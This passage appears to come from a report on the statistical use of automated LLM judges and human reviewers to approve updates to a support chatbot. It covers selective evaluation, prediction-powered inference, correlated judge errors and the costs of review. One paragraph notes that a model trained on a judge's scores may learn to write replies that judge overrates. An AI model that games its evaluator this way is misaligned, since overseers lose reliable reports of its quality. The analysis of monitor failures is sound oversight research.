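A judge could still handle the easy cases if its confidence showed which ones they were. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops a method for this, called selective evaluation, and applies it to pairs of replies, where the judge predicts which reply people would prefer. The method works in four steps.

1. People label a few hundred pairs, drawn at random from the kind of material that the judge will assess later. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500.
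2. The judge assesses the same pairs and attaches a confidence to each verdict.
3. The company sets a target, for example that the judge must agree with people on at least 85% of the pairs it decides. Starting with a very high confidence threshold, software counts the disagreements above it and calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. It then lowers the threshold in small steps and stops before this upper limit exceeds 15%.
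4. On new pairs, the judge decides only if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise the pair goes to a stronger model with its own threshold, and if no model is confident enough, the pair remains undecided.

A company could send the undecided pairs to people, which makes this a form of escalation.

The upper limit in the third step protects against lucky samples. If the judge disagrees with people on 20 of 200 labelled pairs, the observed rate is 10% and the 90% confidence upper limit is about 13%, so the threshold passes. With 4 disagreements in 40 pairs, the observed rate is still 10%, but the upper limit is 19%, so the threshold fails.

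Jung and colleagues tested the method on conversations between chatbots and real users, randomly dividing the data into labelled and test pairs 1,000 times. Without a threshold, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of pairs. A threshold based on GPT-4's observed disagreement rate alone met the 85% target in only 54% of the divisions. With the upper limit, a series of three models met the target in 91% of the divisions, which is about the method's guaranteed rate, and decided 63% of the pairs.

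The better the judge's confidence predicts its agreement with people, the more pairs it can decide. On one benchmark GPT-4 agreed with people 72% of the time, but its stated probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average because it was overconfident. Jung and colleagues cut the average error to just under 10 points by having the model imitate a panel. They showed it a few choices by one annotator, asked for a verdict, repeated this with examples from other annotators and averaged the answers. Confidence fell when the imitated annotators disagreed. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be calibrated differently.

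The pairs the models left undecided were also harder for people. An average of 90% of human annotators chose the majority's answer when the models decided, compared with 82% when the models abstained. Reviewers who receive only escalated cases will therefore disagree more than reviewers who read a random sample, and this extra disagreement isn't a sign that the panel has got worse.

For an approval gate, the company should limit the share of bad replies that the judge confidently passes, rather than set a target for agreement with reviewers. Only 4% of the support chatbot's replies to people in distress are bad, so a judge that confidently passed every reply would agree with perfect reviewers 96% of the time. If a harmful update made 10% of replies bad, the judge would still agree 90% of the time, which meets an 85% target without catching a single bad reply. Checking the limit on bad replies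 takes many more labels, because 500 random replies from the current version contain only about 20 bad ones. Even if the judge confidently passed none of those 20, it might still confidently pass up to 14% of bad replies in the long run.

### Correcting the judge's average with a human sample

The decision to approve an update depends on the share of its replies that are bad. An automated judge can help estimate this share even if its verdicts on single replies are too unreliable to use. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements.

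The judge first scores a large set of replies. People then check a smaller random set, which the judge also scores, and the difference between their verdicts corrects the judge's average:

estimated bad-reply rate = judge's rate on the large set + (people's rate − judge's rate on the checked set)

Suppose the judge scores 1,000 of the support chatbot's replies and calls 8% of them bad. People check another 200 and find 22 bad replies (11%), while the judge flags 16 of the same 200 (8%). The judge has undercounted by 3 percentage points, so adding 3 points to its 8% for the 1,000 replies gives a corrected estimate of 11%.

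The correction removes the judge's bias, but whether it also makes the estimate more precise depends on how often the judge and the people disagree:

standard error = √(variance of the judge's errors / replies checked by people + variance of the judge's verdicts / replies scored only by the judge)

Each of the judge's verdicts scores −1 for a missed bad reply, +1 for a false flag and 0 for agreement with people. If the judge missed 8 of the 22 bad replies and wrongly flagged 2 good ones, it disagreed with people on 5% of the 200. The variance of these scores is then about 0.049, and the standard error is √(0.049/200 + 0.074/1,000), or 1.8 percentage points. Without the judge, the 200 human verdicts would have a standard error of 2.2 points, and people would have to read about 307 replies to reduce it to 1.8.

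If the judge missed 12 bad replies and wrongly flagged 6 good ones, it would disagree with people on 9% of the replies. The standard error would be 2.3 points, so the gain would vanish. A judge that passed every reply would disagree with people on 11%, which is only slightly worse.

*PPI++* (2023) describes a refinement that multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. A poor judge gets a weight near 0, so the result depends almost entirely on the human verdicts.

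| Method | Standard error with 5% disagreement | Standard error with 9% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human verdicts alone | 2.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| The same with a tuned weight | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |

In large samples, the tuned version is never less precise than the human verdicts alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that corrections of this kind can do worse than human verdicts alone when there are very few human verdicts, and its software requires at least 15. Having the judge score more replies doesn't make up for a shortage of human verdicts. Even with an unlimited number of judged replies, the untuned version's standard error at 5% disagreement would be 1.6 points, because only 200 replies have human verdicts to check the judge against.

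At the support chatbot's gate, perfect reviewers who read 200 replies catch 94% of harmful updates and block 3% of good ones. If an automated judge scored another 1,000 replies, catching 70% of bad ones and wrongly flagging 1% of good ones, the company could catch about 99% of harmful updates without blocking more good ones. When bad replies are rare, false flags are the main thing that makes a judge useless. If this judge wrongly flagged 10% of good replies instead, it would disagree with people on 12% of a harmful update's replies, and the untuned combined estimate would be less precise than the reviewers' own count.

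The human sample must be random. If people check only the replies that the judge scored with low confidence, the correction will reflect its errors on hard cases rather than on all replies. Developers also must not tune the judge on the 200 replies used to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this "double-dipping" and shows with housing data that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. If developers rewrite the judge's instructions until it agrees with the reviewers on those 200 replies, it will probably disagree with them more often on the next 1,000.

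Even when applied perfectly, the correction only estimates what the reviewers would have found if they had read everything. If they overlook cold replies, those replies will be missing from the corrected rate too.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

Selective evaluation guarantees the judge's accuracy only on average, so the judge can still get one kind of message wrong every time. Suppose 1% of the support chatbot's distressed customers have had a miscarriage and mention it only indirectly, perhaps by asking to return a pram. About five of them would appear among 500 labelled cases. The judge could confidently approve bad replies to all five and still meet its target.

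Some evidence suggests that automated judges do worse when people are less open. In the VERA-MH study, the judge's ratings matched the clinicians' more closely when the simulated users talked freely about suicide or were in immediate danger, although the groups were small. A judge can also recognise what a case involves and still reach the wrong verdict, as Anthropic's automated check did when it misjudged users' consent.

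Escalation can't catch errors that the judge makes with no sign of doubt. The company can look for them by having people read a sample of the replies that the judge passed with confidence, and by writing unusual kinds of test messages. A random sample will contain few of the rarest cases, so it can't replace the written tests.

### Faults that judges share

A judge may also approve a fault because it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model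 did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

If the support chatbot and its judge come from the same model family, both may favour a stock phrase of sympathy followed immediately by the refund rules. Using a judge from another company may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of replies with a known better answer. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Under the formula for the effective sample size of repeated replies, three judges with this correlation provide as much evidence as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges.

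Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference answers. If 3% of those answers were wrong, three good judges would all appear to make the same mistake on most of those pairs. If each judge also made independent errors on 5% of pairs, the measured correlation between their errors would be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately adding wrong labels hardly changed their results, but they used ten weaker judges, whose frequent errors would hide the effect. The true correlation between the best judges could therefore be lower than 0.56, though it is probably not zero.

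On 300 comparisons about safety, the same three judges were right only 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. Adding weaker judges made the errors more independent but did not always improve the verdicts. On the 400 pairs, a vote of eleven judges, some strong and some weak, was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges.

Shared errors also make results look more certain than they are. If ten judges each assess 100 pairs, an analyst might wrongly count 1,000 independent votes. Hossain and colleagues found that, on one set of questions, counting this way produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once. A company that wants more certainty about an update should have its judges read more replies rather than adding judges for the same ones.

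### An update can make the judge's calibration obsolete

An automated judge's error rates, measured on the old version of a company's chatbot, may not apply to the new one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example. Two judges marked biology answers from the models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and Fiedler corrected their counts with the formula given earlier for reviewers and planted replies. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but when the correction used one set of error rates for both models, it put Gemma 3 behind by 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. Both confidence intervals excluded zero.

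The correction failed because the judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as

J = share of correct answers it accepts + share of wrong answers it rejects − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1, and random guessing gives 0. One judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for Gemma 3. The correction divides by J, so a low J greatly magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Prediction-powered inference with fresh human labels for each model put Gemma 3 ahead by about 14 or 15 points, which was too large a lead.

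These judges were unusually poor, but the results were also misleading in mathematics, where the judges did better. J was between 0.40 and 0.67 there, and the two models were almost tied, with a true difference of 0.3 points, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 9 and 6 points. Most candidate updates are near-ties too, so even a moderate change in the judge's accuracy could decide whether the company blocks one.

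Jung and colleagues found less of a problem when they set their thresholds on replies from one group of models and tested them on replies from another. They still met the target agreement more than 90% of the time. But each group contained several models, whose peculiarities may have averaged out. At an approval gate, all the new replies come from one model, and if that model was trained with the judge's scores as a reward, it may have learned to write the kind of reply this judge overrates.

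The VERA-MH results also suggest that a judge's accuracy depends on which chatbot it is rating. With GPT-4o as the judge, alpha with the clinicians' majority was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o, but 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o's conversations, so these may have been easier to rate.

The safest policy is to collect new human verdicts on every candidate update. Changing the automated judge is less expensive, because the company can run the new judge on replies that people have already labelled.

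### Agreement with a panel that is itself divided

Disagreement among experts limits how often an automated judge can match them. If two clinicians agree on a yes-or-no verdict 74% of the time, about the middle of OpenAI's range, even a judge that always predicts the majority view will match a randomly chosen clinician only 74% to 85% of the time. The exact figure depends on whether the disagreement is spread over all responses or concentrated on a few. A requirement of 90% agreement on every response would therefore be impossible to meet, and a judge that appeared to meet it would deserve suspicion.

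Scoring an automated judge against the majority verdict raises the measured agreement but hides disagreement among the clinicians. In the VERA-MH study, the clinicians were unanimous on 75% of the ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. A judge that sides with the majority in such a case counts as correct, even though a clinician thought the response dangerous.

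A judge's consistency can also make one panel's preferences look like an objective standard. The VERA-MH judges gave nearly the same ratings when they repeated the task, with alphas between 0.92 and 0.98 over five runs. If the company calibrated its judge on the psychiatrist who wanted an explicit disclaimer in every reply, the judge would apply that rule consistently to thousands of replies, but another psychiatrist would still reject the rule. The company therefore has to settle its written policy before calibrating the judge, and recalibrate it when the policy changes.

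### Splitting the support chatbot's review

For each candidate update, the company could have the judge score replies to 1,000 messages from people in distress, while its reviewers still read 200. If the judge is unsure about 100 of the replies, the reviewers would read all of those and a random 100 of the other 900, mixed together and without seeing the judge's verdicts.

If the reviewers find 50 bad replies among the uncertain ones and 3 among the rest, each of those 3 counts as nine, because they read only one in nine of the rest. The estimated total is 50 + 9 × 3 = 77 bad replies in 1,000. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 200 replies chosen at random. The gain in precision is small, but the developers get 53 bad replies to learn from instead of about 15.

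The 100 randomly chosen replies also test the judge. If reviewers normally find about three bad replies among them, chance alone would produce eight or more in only about 1% of reviews. A count that high means that the judge is passing faults it used to catch, or that the update has a fault the judge never recognised. The reviewers should then set the judge's scores aside and read more of the replies it passed before anyone decides on the release.

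## Weighing the cost of review against the cost of error

Even with an automated judge, the support chatbot's reviewers read 200 replies for every candidate update. This review costs money and delays the release, while a harmful update hurts people in ways that have no market price. A company can only compare the two by putting a figure on each. Even rough figures help, because they show which quantities most affect the comparison.

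### When a review pays

If the company releases an update without review, its expected loss is p × L, where p is the chance that the update is harmful and L is the loss when a harmful update goes live.

With a review, the company pays its reviewers (R) and bears the cost of delay (D) whatever they decide. It still loses L if the update is harmful and the reviewers miss it. If the update is good and they block it, the company loses B. With a catch rate of c and a false-block rate of f, the review is worthwhile when

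p × L > R + D + p × (1 − c) × L + (1 − p) × f × B

Subtracting p × (1 − c) × L from both sides leaves

p × c × L > R + D + (1 − p) × f × B

The left side is the loss that the review prevents on average, and the right side is what the review costs. Solving for p gives the lowest chance of harm at which a review pays:

p > (R + D + f × B) / (c × L + f × B)

The table uses invented prices to apply this to the support chatbot. The catch rate and false-block rate come from the earlier calculation for one reviewer who flags 70% of bad replies and 10% of good ones.

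| Quantity | Meaning | Value for one reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| c | Share of harmful updates caught | 45% |
| f | Share of good updates blocked | 5% |
| L | 60 extra bad replies in a week, at $500 each | $30,000 |
| R | Ten hours of reading at $100 an hour | $1,000 |
| D | A short delay | $500 |
| B | Rework and a later release for a good update | $2,000 |

The threshold is (1,000 + 500 + 100) / (13,500 + 100), or about 12%. If 5 of the chatbot's 52 updates a year are harmful, the average update has a 9.6% chance of harm, so reviewing every update would lose money. Over a year, one reviewer would prevent losses of $67,500 on average, but the reviews and delays would cost $78,000 and the false blocks another $4,700.

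The company does better if it can tell which updates are risky. Suppose all five harmful updates are among the 20 that retrain the model or change its reward signal. Each of those 20 then has a 25% chance of being harmful, and reviewing only them would leave the company $36,000 better off than no review. Sorting updates by what developers changed can therefore matter more than how well reviewers judge them.

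### One reviewer or three

A majority vote of three independent reviewers catches 77% of harmful updates and also blocks about 5% of good ones. The panel costs $3,000, compared with $1,000 for one reviewer, which raises the break-even chance of harm to about 15.5%. Even above that threshold, one reviewer may still be the better choice. The panel's extra 32 percentage points of catch rate are worth the extra $2,000 only if the chance of harm times the loss (p × L) exceeds $6,250. With a loss of $30,000, the chance of harm must be above 21%.

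The 20 risky updates pass that test. Three reviewers would leave the company $44,000 better off over the year, compared with $36,000 for one. But if a shared cue led all three to the same verdict on half of the replies, the panel would do better than a single reviewer only when the chance of harm exceeded about 60%.

### Larger losses and quicker rollbacks

The loss grows with the time a harmful update stays live. The next table keeps all the other prices the same.

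| Time until rollback | Loss | One reviewer pays above | Three reviewers pay above | Three beat one above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $4,300 | 79% | Never | Never |
| 4 days | $17,100 | 20% | 27% | 36% |
| 1 week | $30,000 | 12% | 16% | 21% |
| 6 weeks | $180,000 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.5% |

Faster detection can substitute for review. A company that would take six weeks to notice cold replies should have three people review almost any update that might cause them, while one that would notice within a day hardly needs a review. Cutting the time to rollback from a week to four days would save the company about $64,000 a year on five harmful updates, nearly as much as one reviewer's catches are worth. But detecting changes in a quality like tone also requires people to read conversations, and the cost of their time offsets some of that saving.

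A limited release also reduces the loss. If 10% of users get a harmful update for a week, the loss is $3,000, and one reviewer working before the release could prevent only $1,350 of it, even if everyone knew the update was harmful. Reading conversations during the trial, however, protects the other 90% of users from a full release.

Delay raises the threshold at which review is worth its cost. Holding back an update for a week costs $5,000 if it would prevent ten bad replies in that time, and with D at $5,000, one reviewer is worth the cost only above 45%. The threshold also depends on the reviewers' skill. If training on people's approval made an update's faults so hard to spot that reviewers caught only 10% of harmful versions, as in the earlier example, the threshold would be 52%. With perfect reviewers, it would fall to 5.5%.

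### Chow's rule for refusing to decide

Engineers faced a similar choice in the 1950s when building machines to read printed characters for offices. A smudged character might be a 3 or an 8. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) chose the decisions that minimise expected loss, using weights set in advance for the consequences of each decision. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for when such a machine should reject a character instead of guessing.

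If a correct answer costs nothing, Chow's rule is to refuse to answer when

probability of being wrong > cost of refusing / cost of a mistake

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a rule for yes-or-no questions. If the penalty for refusing to answer is 0.2 times the penalty for a mistake, the program should output "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, output "no" when it is below 20%, and refuse to answer in between.

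For an approval gate, releasing an update automatically is like answering, and sending it to reviewers is like refusing. A mistake costs $30,000 and a review, including its delay, costs $1,500, so under Chow's rule reviewers would check every update with more than a 5% chance of harm. The threshold for the gate is 12% because reviewers miss some harmful updates and block some good ones. A company that used Chow's threshold would order too many reviews.

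Like Chow's rule, the gate needs a second threshold. If an update is very likely to be harmful, the company should drop it without paying anyone to read its replies. Permanently dropping a good update loses its whole value, perhaps $20,000. This is more than B, because developers can usually answer the reviewers' objections and release a wrongly blocked update later. With these figures, the cheapest choice is to release the update if its chance of harm is below 12%, use one reviewer up to 21% and three up to about 61%, and drop it above that. If the update were worth only $2,000, review would never be the cheapest choice, and the company should release the update if its chance of harm is below about 6% and otherwise drop it.

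*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of programs that can decline to answer, distinguishes two reasons for declining. A case may be ambiguous, for example because the same inputs lead to different outcomes, and more training data won't remove this ambiguity. A case may also be unlike anything in the training data. Many programs that report high confidence cannot recognise such a case, because they have learned the boundary between answers but not which inputs are familiar.

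A company's records have the same limitation. A history of five harmful updates in 52 is weak evidence about the first update that gives the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations. For a new kind of change, the company should set p well above its historical average until it has some experience with such changes.

### What approval costs in hospitals

Several hospitals have measured the burden of human approval in live use. Their clinicians edit AI-drafted replies, as the physicians in the planted-error study did, but then send them to real patients.

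Health care staff discarded most of the replies that AI drafted to patient messages. Staff at nine Colorado clinics used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12% (English, Laughlin and colleagues, *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, 2024). At Stanford, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, 2024). The share in New York was 19.4% (*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, 2025). Physicians in another trial, described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), used 17.5%. The share rose to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses, but only 2.6% of the drafts went out with little or no editing.

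A discarded draft isn't necessarily bad. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians rated AI-written and human-written replies and showed almost no agreement on whether a draft was usable (intraclass correlation 0.012). Much of the variation in whether drafts are used may therefore depend on who opens the message.

The AI-drafted replies mostly did not save time. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, ran the best-controlled trial. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians in San Diego to get access to drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had no access. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts raised reading time by 21.8% (95% interval 5.2% to 41.0%) and made replies 17.9%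 longer. Writing time fell by 5.9%, but this could be due to chance. At Stanford, the average time from opening a message to sending the reply was 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that followed 100 clinicians at a hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. They started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but kept a substantial part of its text in only a quarter of all replies. In that quarter, the median reading time was 53 seconds and the median writing time was 74, compared with 34 and 88 when clinicians started from a blank page. The median total was 153 seconds with the draft and 157 without. Clinicians who started with a draft and then replaced nearly all of it took 171 seconds. Clinicians chose when to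 use a draft, so harder messages may explain part of these differences.

Time spent reading unused drafts can cancel the time saved by useful ones. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives median response times in the New York study of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without. But the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply. If staff used the draft in 19.4% of their replies to the other 20%, saving 24 seconds each time averages less than one second per incoming message, which is less time than it would take to glance at each draft.

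*An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) found a clear time saving in a pilot with 323 users, who used 38% of the drafts and saved an average of 13 seconds per message. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians only 3, so the saving was greatest for the people who exercise the least medical judgement.

Approval can also feel less demanding without taking less time. Among the 73 Stanford clinicians who answered surveys before and after the pilot, average task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and work exhaustion also fell. Fewer than half of the participants answered both surveys and the study had no control group, so enthusiasts may account for some of the change. Even so, the hours in R don't fully measure the burden of review.

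These trials mostly used GPT-4, and newer models write better drafts. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) found that clinicians preferred two newer hospital-run systems' drafts for 51 messages, especially for completeness and empathy. They expected to edit these drafts less but still had occasional concerns about the medical advice. JUCM, a trade journal for urgent care, reports that the best models in another 2026 study cut clinicians' expected editing by 25% to 26%. Less editing shortens approval only if reading doesn't take correspondingly longer.

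### Checking the invented prices against the trials

Ten hours for 200 replies is plausible. It allows three minutes each, and Stanford's clinicians spent about two minutes reading a message and any draft before they began to write, which would leave the chatbot's reviewers about a minute for their five questions. The pay is more doubtful. At $300 an hour, a single reviewer would be worthwhile only above 26%.

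The cost rule also works for single messages. Hu and colleagues report that about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. Suppose a clinician earning $100 an hour spends two minutes on each draft and catches a third of such errors, about the rate in the planted-error study of physicians. Review is then worth its cost if a dangerous message would cost more than about $140. If only one draft in 1,000 were dangerous, the threshold would be $10,000, which is still low for an error that risks death.

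If hospital clinicians read every draft properly, however, the system saves little or no time. A manager who wants savings must get them to read less, although they already miss most planted errors. A chatbot company that buys an automated judge and expects its panel to shrink will face the same pressure.

The physicians' edits also suggest that reviewers may overlook tone. In the examples that Tai-Seale and colleagues published, physicians often kept the draft's friendly opening and rewrote the medical advice. This made sense for a message about knee pain, but in a reply to someone who is grieving, the friendly opening needs the most review.

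### Guessing the chance and size of harm

A company has to guess the two most important numbers in the rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes the same problem with Chow's rule, which needs exact probabilities that nobody has in practice and costs that are usually unknown. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

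The company only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold, not its exact value, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out for Chow's rule. Even this can be hard to determine, because with 5 harmful updates in 52, the 95% interval for the long-run rate runs from about 4% to 21%. At the lower end, the company shouldn't review an average update, and at the upper end it should consider three reviewers.

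Mistakes near the threshold cost little. If the chance of harm is 9.6% and the company reviews anyway, it wastes about $290 per update. If the chance is 20% and the company doesn't review, it loses about $1,100. Systematic bias is more worrying than random error, which is a reason for someone outside the development team to estimate p.

An error in estimating L can do more damage. Suppose the company has an 80% chance of noticing a harmful update after a week and a 20% chance of taking six weeks. The average loss is then $60,000, twice the loss in the usual case, and the threshold falls to 6%. Reviewing every weekly update, which looked wasteful before, would now be worth the cost.

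A company that finds $500 per bad reply arbitrary can instead calculate the cost per bad reply at which review breaks even. With a 9.6% chance of harm and a week until rollback, one reviewer breaks even when each extra bad reply costs about $610. Managers then have to say whether they would pay $610 to spare one distressed person a bad reply. They may find that easier to discuss than the value of empathy, and others can challenge their recorded answer.

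### Rare catastrophes

Most of the expected loss from an update can come from an event that has never happened. Suppose one update in 1,000 causes a death, perhaps by encouraging somebody to harm themselves, and the company counts each death as a loss of $10 million. That adds $10,000 to the expected loss from each update, more than three times the $2,900 from ordinary bad replies.

Review would prevent only a little of the loss, because even perfect reviewers would have at most an 18% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one distressed conversation in 1,000. They would prevent an average loss of $1,800, just enough to pay for one reviewer. If the chance were one in 10,000, they would prevent a loss of $180, and if it were one in 100, $18,000.

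Nobody can use the chatbot's own history to tell these cases apart. At one update a week, the company would need about 58 years without such a death to be 95% confident that the chance per update was below one in 1,000. The $10 million figure is just as open to dispute. The rule can justify no review or an enormous one, depending on the guesses for the probability and the dollar figure.

A more sensible approach is to keep such harms out of the average and let failures on the tests with provocative messages block a release on their own, regardless of the calculated cost of ordinary coldness. The company still faces a trade-off in deciding how many of these messages to write, but it no longer has to act as if it knows the probability of a death.

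### Who pays and who saves

The $500 per bad reply includes harm to the customer, which the company doesn't necessarily pay for. If a bad reply costs the company itself $50 in lost business and complaints, a harmful update costs it $3,000 a week. One reviewer would prevent at most $1,350 of that and cost $1,500, including the delay, so a company that counted only its own money would never review an update, however likely it was to be harmful.

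Courts and tribunals can make a company pay some of the cost of its AI's errors, as one did after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed Jake Moffatt. A customer who got a correct but heartless answer, however, would have much less to show a tribunal than Moffatt had. Companies are therefore least likely to pay for the faults that most need human judgement.

Reviewers can also end up doing unpaid work. AJMC (2026), a managed-care publication, reports researchers' warning that clinicians will keep doing unpaid after-hours work unless health systems schedule time for messages. American billing codes cover some of this work, but only when it takes more than five minutes of a clinician's time within seven days, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. The average Stanford reply took about four and a half minutes. If the chatbot's reviewers have to fit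 their 200 replies around another job, R will look smaller in the accounts than it is, because some of their time will be unpaid.

Adding everybody's gains and losses together can also let small gains for many people outweigh serious harm to a few. Suppose a harmful update gives the chatbot's other 199,000 weekly conversations slightly faster answers, worth 20 cents each. That is $39,800 a week, more than the $30,000 loss to people in distress. By this calculation, releasing the update would be worthwhile even if the company were certain that 60 more people in distress would get a bad reply.

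Some would accept that result, since people make similar trade-offs whenever they allow a useful but risky product. Others would object that saving many people a few seconds can't make up for hurting a recently bereaved person. A company that shares the second view can set a maximum rate of bad replies to people in distress and use the cost rule only to choose among policies that stay within that limit.

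### Decisions that people may be owed

A deeper objection is that some decisions should involve a human regardless of the cost. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation contains a version of this idea. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right doesn't depend on whether a human would decide more accurately. Its defenders can argue that a person can listen to reasons, make an exception and answer for the result, and that these things matter to someone who has lost a benefit or a job.

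Most of a support chatbot's replies are too minor for that law to cover, but the moral argument could still apply to a person in crisis. The argument is strongest when a human pays attention. If reviewers approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did, their approval gives the customer very little of what she is owed under that argument. Anyone who values human attention for its own sake therefore also has to care how often reviewers catch errors.

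If a company owes a grieving customer a person's attention, an approval gate is also a strange way to provide it. The reviewers read replies to other people's messages before the release, and nobody at the company has to read what this customer wrote. Letting her talk to a person would meet the duty directly.

Having staff take over conversations with distressed users also costs money. The program that looks for distress flags 3,000 conversations a week, 900 of them correctly. If staff spent 15 minutes on each of the 900 and two minutes returning each of the others to the chatbot, they would need 295 hours, or $11,800 a week at $40 an hour. Keeping those 900 people away from harmful updates would be worth about $2,600 a week on average. To justify the remaining $9,200 at $500 per bad reply avoided, staff would have to give a bad reply in fewer than 2% of the 900 conversations, half the chatbot's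 rate. Someone who believes that mourners are owed a conversation with a person would hire the staff even if they did no better than the chatbot.
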